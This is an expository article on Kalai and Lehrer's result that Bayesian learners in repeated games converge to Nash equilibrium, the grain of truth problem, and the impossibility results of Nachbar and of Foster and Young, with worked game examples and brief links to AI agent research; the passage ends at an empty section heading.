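# Kalai and Lehrer's "Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium" and the grain of truth problem

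## Repeated games, beliefs and the grain of truth

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is the standard solution concept in game theory, but its definition does not explain why players who do not know each other's strategies would come to play one. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) gave an answer for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with private beliefs about how the others will play, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and chooses a strategy that maximises expected payoff under those beliefs. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually choose, the players eventually predict the play accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium. They need to know their own payoffs but not each other's.

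Most of the later debate concerns the condition on beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer (1990) put it most simply in a working paper of the same title, for two players: a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give some positive probability to the strategy that the opponent has chosen. The probability can be tiny. (The 1993 version needs only a weaker condition, absolute continuity.)

Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the problem because learning machines face it too. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, usually assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents that are also learning. Each agent then has to predict others that are predicting it, and the paper relies on a grain of truth to make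 these predictions consistent. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, had already used a theoretical device called a reflective oracle to build a large class of strategies with the required property.

### The game and the players' beliefs

A *stage game* is a one-round game in which each player simultaneously picks an action from a finite list, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a penny, and the first wins 1 if the sides match while the second wins 1 if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so the players must randomise in any equilibrium.

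In a *repeated game*, players play the same stage game forever, in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here, everyone sees all past actions. Players discount later payoffs, multiplying the payoff of round t by δ^t, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in every round then adds up to 1/(1−δ), which is 10 for a patient player with δ = 0.9 and about 1.11 for an impatient one with δ = 0.1.

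A *strategy* is a rule giving the probability of each action after every possible history of past actions, including histories that never come about. The AI papers call it a policy. The *play path* is the infinite sequence of actions that the players actually take. With two players and two actions each, a plan for the first three rounds must cover 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories, so a player who never randomises has 2^21 plans, or about two million. The infinite game has uncountably many strategies, but a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many of them, so no single belief contains a grain of truth against every possible opponent.

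A *belief* is a probability distribution over the opponents' strategies. Suppose a player gives strategy s the probability w(s), and s would have produced the action just observed with probability p(s). Bayesian updating replaces w(s) with w(s)p(s) divided by the sum of this product over all strategies in the belief. Strategies that made the observed action likely gain weight. A strategy that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives, so the grain of truth must be present in the initial belief.

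Players of this kind hold beliefs over full strategies, which can take account of threats, promises and the opponent's own learning. Beliefs are much simpler in *fictitious play*, an older model in which each player assumes that the opponent draws an action from the same fixed distribution every round and estimates that distribution from past frequencies. If fictitious play converges to fixed behaviour, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but convergence is not guaranteed, as Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes.

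A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's expected discounted payoff, either against given strategies or against a belief. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. A Bayesian player responds to a belief, which may be wrong, and the question is whether experience corrects it. Experience may correct it only approximately, which is why we need the *ε-Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that the strategies in an ε-equilibrium can be far from those in every exact equilibrium.

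### A prisoner's dilemma with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate their idea with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, and in this version a player earns the following in each round:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

In a single round, defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game is repeated, defection is no longer always better, because the opponent can punish it in later rounds.

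In the example, a player following strategy g_t cooperates until round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. So g_0 defects from the start, g_1 cooperates at most once, and g_∞ never defects first. Suppose each player believes that the opponent follows g_t with probability (1/3)^(t+1) for each finite t, so 1/3 for g_0, 1/9 for g_1 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and g_∞ has the remaining 1/2.

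Now let the players cooperate for a while. Cooperation in round 0 rules out g_0, cooperation in round 1 rules out g_1, and after t cooperative rounds the surviving strategies with a finite defection date have a total prior probability of 3^(−t)/2. The updated probability of g_∞ is therefore

(1/2) / (1/2 + 3^(−t)/2) = 1/(1 + 3^(−t)),

which is 3/4 after one round, 9/10 after two and 27/28 after three. The player's estimate of the chance that the opponent defects in the coming round falls accordingly, from 1/3 at the start to 1/6, 1/15 and 1/42.

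What should the players do? Take δ = 0.9 and any history on which both have cooperated so far. The opponent follows g_∞ with probability at least 1/2, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 3/(1−0.9) = 30, so following g_∞ is worth at least 15 even if every other case yields nothing. Defecting now brings at most 4 in the current round. Every strategy in the family answers with permanent defection, so the rest is worth at most 1 per round from the next round on, or 9, for a total of 13. (At the very start the exact values are 20 for g_∞ and 12 for defecting at once.)

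Since 15 exceeds 13 after every cooperative history, it is never optimal to be the first to defect. Once somebody has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should too. The best response is therefore g_∞. Both players choose it, and each had given probability 1/2 to the other choosing it. They cooperate forever and grow increasingly certain that cooperation will continue. The pair (g_∞, g_∞) is a Nash equilibrium.

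With δ = 0.1 and the same beliefs, the outcome is the opposite. Defecting at once earns 3 on average in round 0 and about 0.11 afterwards. Cooperating in round 0 earns only 2 on average, and even earning 4 in every later round, which is impossible, would add only about 0.44. Both players therefore choose g_0. Each gave that strategy probability 1/3, so the grain of truth is present again, and after one round each is certain of the other's strategy. Mutual defection forever is also a Nash equilibrium.

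Under these beliefs, g_∞ is worth 2/(1−δ) at the start and immediate defection is worth (3−2δ)/(1−δ), so the switch comes at δ = 1/2, where the two are equal. Players who were certain of facing g_∞ would need less patience, so doubt about the opponent makes cooperation harder to sustain. For the case of certainty, the formula in Garrido-Merchán divides the gain from defecting on a cooperator (4−3) by the difference between the payoff of defecting on a cooperator and the payoff of mutual defection (4−1), which gives a threshold of 1/3.

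Initial beliefs matter in the same way. Even at δ = 0.9, a player who gave g_0 a probability above 17/18, and g_∞ the remainder, would defect immediately. Two such players would reach the bad equilibrium, and each would see the defection they expected, so learning in this model leads to an equilibrium but not necessarily a good one.

Whatever a player believes about which g_t the opponent follows, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and each choice is itself one of the g_t. For instance, a player who is sure of facing g_5 should defect one round earlier and so follow g_4. Best responses therefore stay within the family, regardless of the numbers. If every belief also gives positive probability to every member of the family, each player has a grain of truth about the other. This second condition is needed because two players who were both certain of g_5 would both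 follow g_4, and in round 4 each would see a defection that they had thought impossible.

### Beliefs about an opponent who is also reasoning

In general the beliefs are much harder to arrange, because the problem is circular. A player's belief about a reasoning opponent must cover the strategy the opponent will choose. That strategy is a best response to the opponent's own belief, which must in turn cover the first player's strategy, and the first player cannot choose a strategy before settling on a belief. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) observe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that if each player tries to simulate the other's decision procedure and respond to the result, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither ever finishes.

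*Tit-for-tat* is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous action. Leike and colleagues remark that adding this one strategy to the family above is enough to break the match between beliefs and best responses, since the best response is then no longer always in the family.

The payoffs of the earlier example, with δ = 0.9, show why. Suppose a player believes that the opponent follows g_0 with probability 3/4 and tit-for-tat with probability 1/4. The player's best plan is to defect in round 0 and see what the opponent did. If the opponent defected, it is following g_0, and the player should defect forever. If the opponent cooperated, it is following tit-for-tat, and the player should cooperate from round 1 on, receiving 0 once while the opponent retaliates and 3 in every later round. This plan is worth 14.575. Cooperating from the start, and switching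 to defection if the opponent follows g_0, is worth 14.25, and defecting forever is worth 10.75. Putting a very small probability on the remaining g_t would not change this order.

But the winning plan is not in the enlarged class, because none of the g_t returns to cooperation after a defection and tit-for-tat does not open with a defection. Suppose the opponent also holds beliefs over the enlarged class, but more optimistic ones, and opens with cooperation. It then sees a defection followed by cooperation, which no strategy in its beliefs could have produced against a cooperative opening. Because it had given that sequence probability zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero and so provides no updated belief.

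The best response can fall outside the class even when a player knows the opponent's strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting on a cooperator gives a payoff of 5 instead of 4, and with δ = 0.6, Garrido-Merchán calculates that the best reply to a known tit-for-tat player is to alternate between defection and cooperation. Alternation is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for constant cooperation and 6.5 for constant defection. It is neither tit-for-tat nor any of the g_t, so a class meant to contain best responses would have to include it, and then also the best responses to beliefs that include it.

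The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs give positive probability to every strategy in the class. Leike's thesis credits this formulation to a list of open questions that Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised AI agents, published in 2009. The class has to be large because a tiny one is easy to find. Wyeth and colleagues note that any Nash equilibrium provides one if each player is certain from the outset that the others will play their part in it, but then nobody learns anything. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response but is uncountable, so no belief can give each member positive probability.

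A useful solution has to lie somewhere between these two, but it is hard to find because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the strategies it predicts. Finding a best response to a whole class of strategies tends to take more computation than following any one of them, so the best response tends to fall outside the class. Until 2016, the only classes known to work were small ones such as the g_t family, and most other published results were impossibility results.

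## The case that rational learning leads to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer could prove their theorems without solving the grain of truth problem because they assume that the players' beliefs meet the theorems' condition. They leave open how the players came to hold those beliefs.

### Absolute continuity

We can compare a player's belief with the truth by turning both into forecasts of the play path. The strategies that the players actually follow determine the true probability of every event in the game, such as "both cooperate in round 5" or "player 2 eventually defects". A player who knows its own strategy and holds a belief about the opponent's also assigns each event a probability. A belief spread over many strategies produces the same forecasts as certainty about one suitably randomised strategy, according to *Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article on such models.

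*Absolute continuity* holds if every event with positive true probability also has positive probability under the player's belief. A grain of truth guarantees this, because a belief that gives the opponent's actual strategy positive probability w gives every event at least w times its true probability. Wyeth and colleagues use this bound to distinguish the two conditions.

Kalai and Lehrer show the difference with a variation on their prisoner's dilemma. The player still believes that the opponent will be the first to defect in round t with probability (1/3)^(t+1), and will never do so with probability 1/2. The opponent actually tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to start defecting, so the true probability for round t is (1/2)^(t+1). The belief gives every possible date positive probability, so absolute continuity holds. But there is no grain of truth, because the ratio of true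 to believed probability is (3/2)^(t+1), which is 1.5 for round 0, about 58 for round 9, and grows without bound, so no positive w is small enough.

The player in this example still learns, even though its forecasts get worse while cooperation lasts. The true chance of a defection stays at 1/2 in each round, while the player's estimate falls towards zero as before. But cooperation has only a 1/1024 chance of lasting ten rounds, and once the opponent defects, the player predicts everything correctly.

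Suppose a player is certain that the opponent flips a fair coin every round, but the opponent always shows heads. After a thousand heads the player still expects heads with probability 1/2, because past flips of a fair coin carry no information about later ones. The player can always apply Bayes' rule, since they assign any run of n heads the positive probability 2^(−n). But their belief violates absolute continuity, which also covers infinite events, because "heads forever" has true probability 1 and believed probability 0. As Sandroni (2000) points out in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, players' ability to always update their beliefs does not ensure that they converge to equilibrium.

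### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, if absolute continuity holds for a player's belief, then with probability one, for every ε > 0 there is a round after which the player's forecast of future play stays ε-close to the true distribution.

By Theorem 2, if absolute continuity holds for every player's belief and every player best-responds to its belief, then with probability one, for every ε > 0 there is a round after which play stays ε-close to the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

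In Sandroni's restatement, two forecasts are *ε-close* if their probabilities differ by at most ε for every event, including those arbitrarily far in the future. This is a much stronger requirement than agreement about the next round. In a simulation from QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two observers watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially gives heads a probability of 0.11, and the other gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event about the infinite future still differ by 0.23.

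Absolute continuity is sufficient and necessary for convergence in this strong sense. Sandroni argues that players need less if they only have to predict the near future correctly. In his example, two players earn 2 each if they play top and left, 1 each if they play bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. Suppose each thinks the other plays the better action with some fixed, unknown probability, and considers all values equally likely. Each then expects that action with probability 1/2, which exceeds the 1/3 needed to make top and left worthwhile, so they play top and left forever. After 99 rounds, each expects the other to continue for one more round with probability 100/101, for a hundred more with probability 1/2, and forever with probability 0. Absolute continuity therefore fails, even though the players have followed a Nash equilibrium path since the first round.

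Sandroni proves that a condition weaker than absolute continuity is necessary and sufficient for convergence in the near-future sense. Roughly, some slight change to the players' beliefs must make absolute continuity hold while keeping their strategies almost best responses. So players may still converge to equilibrium in this sense when absolute continuity fails.

### Why forecasts merge with the truth

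The first step of the proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It concerns two observers who see the same data but start from different beliefs. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents it, their forecasts merge under absolute continuity, even for events in the distant future. In this proof, one observer's beliefs are the player's, and the other's are the true probabilities.

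Let Z_t be the true probability of the first t rounds of play, divided by the probability the player's belief gave them at the start. If the next actions have true probability p and the player gave them probability q, the next round multiplies the ratio by p/q. So if the ratio has almost stopped changing, p/q must be close to 1, and the player is forecasting well. The same reasoning applies to any stretch of several rounds.

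To see why the ratio settles down, consider what the player's own belief implies about its next value. Each possible outcome a has believed probability q(a) and would multiply the ratio by p(a)/q(a). The expected next value is therefore

Z_t × Σ q(a) · p(a)/q(a) = Z_t × Σ p(a) = Z_t.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one, here under the believed probabilities. By absolute continuity, any event with believed probability zero also has true probability zero, so the ratio converges with true probability one as well. QuantEcon shows that the limit is also positive with true probability one, so changes in the ratio shrink toward zero relative to the ratio itself. The rest of the proof extends the result from finite stretches of play to all events at once.

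In the original prisoner's dilemma, where both players cooperate forever and each initially gave the other's strategy probability 1/2, the ratio starts 1, 1.5, 1.8, 1.93 and approaches 2. For the player who expects fair coin flips, it doubles every round without limit.

A grain of truth also limits the number of bad forecasts. Suppose that nobody randomises and that a player gave the opponent's strategy an initial probability of 1/1000. The ratio can then never exceed 1000. Each round in which the player gave the opponent's actual action a probability of 0.9 or less multiplies the ratio by at least 1/0.9, so there can be at most 65 such rounds. These rounds can come late, because an opponent may behave predictably for a million rounds and then do something surprising. The theorems therefore give no date by which learning is complete.

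### From accurate forecasts to a Nash equilibrium

The second step combines accurate forecasts with best responses. If a strategy is a best response to a player's initial belief, it is also a best response to the updated belief after any history the player thought possible. Otherwise, the player could have improved the original plan by changing what it prescribed after that history. So once players' forecasts become accurate, each player is responding optimally to an accurate forecast.

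Kalai and Lehrer call this a *subjective equilibrium*. The players may have mistaken beliefs about what would follow actions that nobody takes, and since nobody takes them, further observation can only reinforce those beliefs.

For example, suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.9, both cooperate unconditionally, but each wrongly believes that the other would answer a defection by defecting forever. Given this belief, defection is again worth 13 and cooperation 30, so cooperating is optimal, and both players predict the play perfectly. Absolute continuity holds even though the beliefs about strategies are false, because it concerns only actual play. But the two strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defected forever against an unconditional cooperator would earn 40.

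In the third step, the proof replaces the strategies with others that produce the same play. As long as nobody deviates, everyone continues as before. If one player deviates, the others respond as the deviator expected them to. Deviating therefore yields the payoff the deviator expected, which they had already judged not worthwhile. In the example, each player's new strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which the players still cooperate in every round.

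Forecasts are only approximately correct at any finite date, so the theorem needs an approximate version of this argument. It comes from a companion paper, *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, which Kalai and Lehrer circulated in 1991 and published in 1993. They prove that for every ε there is a smaller tolerance η such that if the players are within η of a subjective equilibrium, their play is ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

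The theorem is therefore about play, not the strategies that produce it. In the example, both players could be wrong forever about how the other would respond to a defection.

### Learning, teaching and early mistakes

Patient players may also try to influence what their opponents learn. Kalai and Lehrer illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield. We can work through a case with these payoffs in each round:

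| | Opponent yields | Opponent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player yields | 0 | 1 |
| Player insists | 2 | −1 |

Let s_k be the strategy of insisting until round k and yielding from then on, unless the opponent yields first, in which case the player insists forever. A player following s_∞ never yields. With δ = 0.9, yielding forever to an opponent who insists is worth 10, and insisting forever against one who yields is worth 20.

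Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 follows s_1 with probability 0.6, s_3 with probability 0.01 and s_∞ with probability 0.39. Player 1 then thinks a short fight is worthwhile, and its best response is s_2, with an expected payoff of 12.68. Player 2 believes that player 1 follows s_2 with probability 0.6 and s_∞ with probability 0.4, so its best response is s_3, with an expected payoff of 10.41. Each belief contains a grain of truth because it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player chooses.

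Both players insist in rounds 0 and 1, each at a loss, hoping to show the other that resistance is pointless. From round 2 on, player 1 yields and player 2 insists. This is equilibrium play, but the strategies were far from an equilibrium at the start. Player 1 earns 6.2 in total. Against the same opponent it could have earned 10 by yielding at once. It could have earned 11.87 by holding out through round 3, when player 2 was going to give up, but it never finds this out.

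The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium of the repeated game players will reach, and there are usually many. *Belief Learning* notes that even if players ignore the future, any sequence of one-round equilibria is possible. Patient players typically have a larger set of equilibria because of the *folk theorem*, a classic result that threats of future punishment can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Mutual defection is one of the possible equilibria, as the earlier example with impatient players showed.

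### Known payoffs, visible actions and independent opponents

The theorems assume that players know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions. Players who don't know their payoffs may rationally never learn them. Suppose a gambler with δ = 0.9 can play one of two slot machines each round. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays either 1 every round or nothing every round, and the gambler thinks the probability that it pays 1 is 1/20. Always playing the first machine is worth 5. Trying the second once, and returning to the first if it pays nothing, is worth (1/20) × 10 + (19/20) × 4.5 = 4.775, so the gambler never tries the second machine, even if it would pay 1 every round.

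If the second machine actually pays 1, the gambler earns half of what is available forever, even though the belief contains a grain of truth and every forecast about the safe machine is correct. A gambler who knew the second machine's payoffs would play it from the start, and one who saw it pay someone else would switch after one round.

Economists call such choices *bandit problems*, and Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Subjective Games and Equilibria*, use them as examples of what happens when players lack objective knowledge of the game. Players who optimise given their own assessments still converge to a subjective equilibrium, but the third step of the proof no longer turns it into a Nash equilibrium. (The AI papers, which allow unknown games, deal with this by making agents explore.)

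A third assumption, which matters only with three or more players, is that each player believes the opponents act independently of one another. Suppose instead that a player expects two opponents to answer a deviation by both going left or both going right, with equal probability. Opponents who randomise independently cannot reproduce this, because if each goes left half the time, they go in different directions half the time. The proof could then not assign the opponents strategies that match the response the deviator expected.

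### Players unsure of each other's payoffs

Kalai and Lehrer derive a corollary for games in which players know their own payoff matrix but not the others'. Chance draws the matrices independently, and everybody knows the probabilities. In a *Harsanyi–Nash equilibrium* of such a game, each player has a plan that specifies a strategy for every matrix the player might have, and each plan is a best response to the others' plans. By the corollary, players who follow these plans eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everybody knows the matrices that were drawn.

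The proof is short because equilibrium guarantees the grain of truth. A player who knows which strategy the opponent would use with each payoff matrix, but not which matrix the opponent has, gives each strategy at least the probability of its matrix. If there are ten equally likely matrices, the opponent's real strategy has a probability of at least 1/10. The argument works for finitely many matrices, or for a countable list in which the real ones have positive probability. It fails for continuously distributed payoffs because each exact matrix then has probability zero.

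*Belief Learning* gives matching pennies as an example. If the players' real payoffs are those of matching pennies, and this combination of payoffs had positive probability, each player's probabilities of choosing heads and tails approach 1/2.

The corollary assumes that the players start in equilibrium in the larger game, so it explains how they come to act as if they knew each other's payoffs, but not how they reached that equilibrium.

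Rational learners also do not necessarily settle into repeating the equilibrium of the one-round game. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, describes a game in which player 2 does not know which of two payoff matrices player 1 has. With one of them, player 1 would earn 13 per round in the one-round equilibrium, but can earn 15 by acting as if it had the other matrix, which leads player 2 to respond differently. Schipper concludes that patient rational learners cannot converge to repeating the one-round equilibrium in both cases, and that patience makes this kind of teaching easier.

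Schipper also questions whether the players can do without knowledge of each other's payoffs. The opponents choose strategies that are optimal for their own payoffs, and absolute continuity requires beliefs that do not exclude the resulting play, so the condition brings in some information about the opponents' payoffs. *Belief Learning* supports this point by showing that if players form their forecasts without regard to the opponents' payoffs, there is always some stage game in which they fail to learn to predict each other while playing best responses.

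## The case that rich beliefs and optimal play conflict

The sceptics accept Kalai and Lehrer's theorem but object that its condition fails for the beliefs a careful player would reasonably hold. John Nachbar developed this objection in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) and strengthened it in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). In a large class of games, if players can learn to predict a rich enough variety of opponents' strategies, their own best responses are not among those strategies.

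A player cannot avoid the problem by preparing for every possible opponent. Any method of forecasting whether the opponent will show heads relies only on past play, so an opponent's strategy can show tails whenever the method gives heads a probability of at least 1/2, and heads otherwise. Against this strategy the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. Nachbar (1996), the working-paper version of the first article, concludes that no belief lets a player learn to predict every opponent. A player who wants to learn has to concentrate on some smaller class of strategies.

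### A small class in matching pennies

The same working paper shows what can go wrong with a very small class of strategies. Suppose each player in matching pennies thinks that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and assigns each possibility positive probability. Players with this belief would learn to predict any of the three strategies. But none of the three is a best response to this belief, because a player who notices that the opponent always shows heads should exploit this, which requires a strategy that depends on what the opponent does.

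Suppose player 1, who wants the pennies to match, opens with heads, and player 2, who wants them to differ, opens with tails. Player 1 sees tails, rules out "always heads", and switches to tails. Player 2 sees heads, rules out "always tails", and stays with tails. Both show tails in round 1, so player 1 wins. Player 2 has now seen heads then tails and concludes that player 1 is tossing a coin. Any action is equally good against a coin, so player 2 may as well keep showing tails.

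Player 1 then wins every round, while player 2 keeps expecting to win half of them. Both players are optimising, but this is not equilibrium play. Player 1's strategy, which opens with heads and then copies player 2's first action, was not one of the three that player 2 considered. We could add it to the class, but Nachbar's theorem shows that such additions do not solve the problem.

### Nachbar's conditions

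The theorem concerns two classes of strategies, one for each player, which we can think of as the strategies that the other player takes seriously. In the version that Norman (2022) uses in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, there are four conditions:

- *Learnability*: if both players use strategies from these classes, each player's forecasts of the next action become accurate, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
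- *Caution and symmetry*: take any deterministic strategy in one player's class and any rule that translates this player's actions into the other's. The other player's class contains a deterministic strategy that plays the translated action in almost every round when the two strategies meet.
- *Purity*: for every randomising strategy in a class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that uses only actions to which the randomising one gives at least some fixed minimum probability.
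- *Consistency*: each player's class contains a best response to that player's own belief, or at least strategies that come as close to one as we like.

Learnability is easy to arrange on its own, because a belief can contain a grain of truth about every strategy in a countable class. Consistency allows players to optimise without leaving their classes.

Caution, symmetry and purity together make the classes varied. The motivation is that a careful player would not overlook a variant as simple as swapping heads and tails, which adds only a few lines to a strategy's program. Any class defined by a standard limit on complexity meets these conditions if the limit is the same for both players. Examples are the strategies that remember at most the last k rounds and those that a computer program can carry out.

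The relevant games are those in which being predictable lowers a player's payoff. A player's *pure maxmin payoff* is the most the player can guarantee per round with a single fixed action. The *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who responds optimally. In matching pennies, where the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser 0, any fixed action can lose every time, so the pure maxmin payoff is 0. The minmax payoff is 1/2, because the opponent can do no better than toss a coin against a player who responds optimally.

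Nachbar's class MM consists of games in which each player's pure maxmin payoff is below their minmax payoff. In these games no beliefs and classes satisfy all four conditions, however patient the players are. Nachbar (2003), the working-paper version of the second article, lists matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games as examples. If players are impatient enough, the four conditions also conflict in every game where neither player has a *weakly dominant* action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does.

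The prisoner's dilemma is exempt because defection is dominant in a single round. The g_t family from the earlier example would violate caution and symmetry anyway, because no strategy in it plays the opposite of g_∞ in almost every round.

### Why the conditions conflict

Suppose that player 1's class in matching pennies contains a deterministic best response, s. Caution and symmetry then imply that player 2's class contains a strategy that, in almost every round, shows the opposite of what s shows. Nachbar calls this strategy the *evil twin* of s. For simplicity, suppose the evil twin shows the opposite in every round, so that player 1 always loses.

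By learnability, player 1 must be able to learn to predict the evil twin. But a player who can predict the losses should stop playing s, even if the player is patient and hopes for later gains. For example, suppose δ = 0.9 and player 1 is 90% sure of losing the next 20 rounds. Even if player 1 expects to win every round after that, and every round in the remaining 10% of cases, continuing with s is worth only about 2.1, compared with 5 for tossing a coin.

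A best response to the initial belief must remain optimal after every history the player thought possible, and learnability requires player 1 to have thought this history possible. So s was not a best response. The argument requires only that player 1 would have learned to predict the evil twin, even if player 2 never plays it.

Randomising does not avoid the conflict. Players can randomise optimally only between equally good actions, so a deterministic strategy that always picks one of these actions is also a best response. By purity, the class contains such a strategy, and it too has an evil twin.

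The argument also holds when players optimise only approximately. Nachbar shows that if a randomising strategy is always within ε of optimal and gives the actions chosen by its deterministic version a probability of at least ξ, the deterministic version is within ε/((1−δ)ξ) of optimal. With δ = 0.9 and ξ = 1/2, this bound is 20ε, so the contradiction remains when ε is small. The 1997 article had largely left open whether players could avoid the contradiction by both randomising and optimising only approximately.

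### Which condition to give up

Players who are both certain that the other tosses a fair coin violate only purity. Tossing a coin is then a best response for each, and both forecast correctly from the start, but they begin in equilibrium rather than learning their way to it. If each also gives some probability to "always heads" or "always tails", their beliefs still contain a grain of truth about a coin-tossing opponent, but tossing a coin is no longer optimal. Nachbar points out that it is optimal only if the player gives both constant strategies a probability of exactly zero. Optimal play can therefore require players to rule out other ordinary strategies completely, even though the condition in the 1993 theorem looks mild because it allows the probability of the truth to be tiny.

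Fictitious play violates consistency, because each player reacts to observed play but believes that the opponent does not. Nachbar remarks that each is, in effect, sure of being the more sophisticated player. In matching pennies, the frequencies of heads and tails still approach one half, even though the players typically never randomise. *Belief Learning* stresses that variants of fictitious play converge in many games, and that the impossibility result concerns which Bayesian models one can build, not whether play converges.

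Making the class larger does not restore consistency. If each player believes that the other remembers at most k rounds, the best response requires a longer memory. Even the class of all strategies that a deterministic computer program can carry out is too small. It is countable, so a belief can cover it, but in matching pennies no program can then carry out a best response or come very close to one. (The class built with reflective oracles does contain best responses, so in games like this it has to violate one of the other conditions.)

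Nachbar's conditions on variety are also open to question because they do not depend on payoffs. A player who knows something about what the opponent wants might reasonably ignore some simple strategies. Nachbar concedes that a convincing theory of how players form beliefs would take payoffs into account, and that prudent players might then violate caution and symmetry.

### Small uncertainty about payoffs

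Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, avoid the question of which beliefs are reasonable because their result holds for any beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions. But it covers a narrower set of games and requires players to optimise exactly.

In their model, every payoff in a game such as matching pennies has a small random amount added to it. These amounts are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, once, before play begins. All the players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs.

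First, suppose both players care only about the current round and forecast well. If player 1 is certain to show heads, player 2 foresees this and shows tails. Player 1 foresees that too and would rather show tails. No pair of certain actions is stable, so at least one player has to randomise, and a player who optimises will randomise only if both actions are exactly equally good.

Suppose player 2 earns 1.01 for showing tails when player 1 shows heads, 1 for showing heads when player 1 shows tails, and nothing otherwise. If player 2 expects player 1 to show heads with probability p, the expected payoff is 1.01p from tails and 1−p from heads. The two are equal only if p is exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975.

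Player 2's forecast depends on initial beliefs and past play, but not on player 2's own random payoffs, which carry no information about player 1. There are only countably many finite histories, so there are only countably many possible forecasts. Because the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that they make player 2 indifferent at any of these forecasts is zero. With probability one, therefore, the players are never indifferent, and at least one of them forecasts badly in every round.

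The proof is harder for patient players, who can reward and punish each other. It has three steps:

1. Apart from the small random amounts, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each can secure about an even share by tossing a coin. If both forecast well, neither can therefore expect much more than an even share.
2. If one player were almost certain to show a particular side, the other could foresee it, win that round and toss a coin from then on. This would be worth more than an even share. So both must randomise, and the argument can be repeated for as many rounds in a row as we like.
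3. Players who randomise for m rounds must be indifferent between showing heads in all of them and showing tails in all of them. When m is large, the difference in value between these two plans always increases with one component of the player's payoffs, so at most one value of that component makes it zero. The probability of drawing exactly that value is zero.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict means only that the average squared error goes to zero, so a player can learn to predict and still make occasional bad forecasts. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all actions. For other finite games, a corollary with normally distributed shocks shows only that failure has positive probability, because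 large shocks can turn any game into one of the problematic kind.

This does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer's corollary about players unsure of each other's payoffs, because the corollary does not cover continuously distributed payoffs. *Belief Learning* explains that with such payoffs, each player's payoffs can fully determine their actions even though those actions look random to an opponent who does not know the payoffs.

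The situation resembles reading the binary digits of a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. All the digits are fixed from the start, but knowing the first thousand doesn't help predict the next. The best forecast always gives a probability of 1/2 that the next digit is 1, so it never approaches the actual digit. Similarly, players can keep learning about their opponent's payoffs without ever learning enough to predict the next action.

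The result applies only when players optimise exactly. When the random amounts are tiny, a player who tosses a coin against a coin-tossing opponent loses almost nothing, so players who tolerate small losses could still approximately play the equilibrium. Norman cites 2015 work by Noguchi showing that some carefully constructed beliefs lead nearly optimal players to an approximate equilibrium, given further conditions on how the players choose and how complex their behaviour is.

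Some AI safety researchers have responded by looking for alternatives to ordinary Bayesian beliefs. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites both impossibility results and suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents can use partial models.

### Learning only what optimal players do

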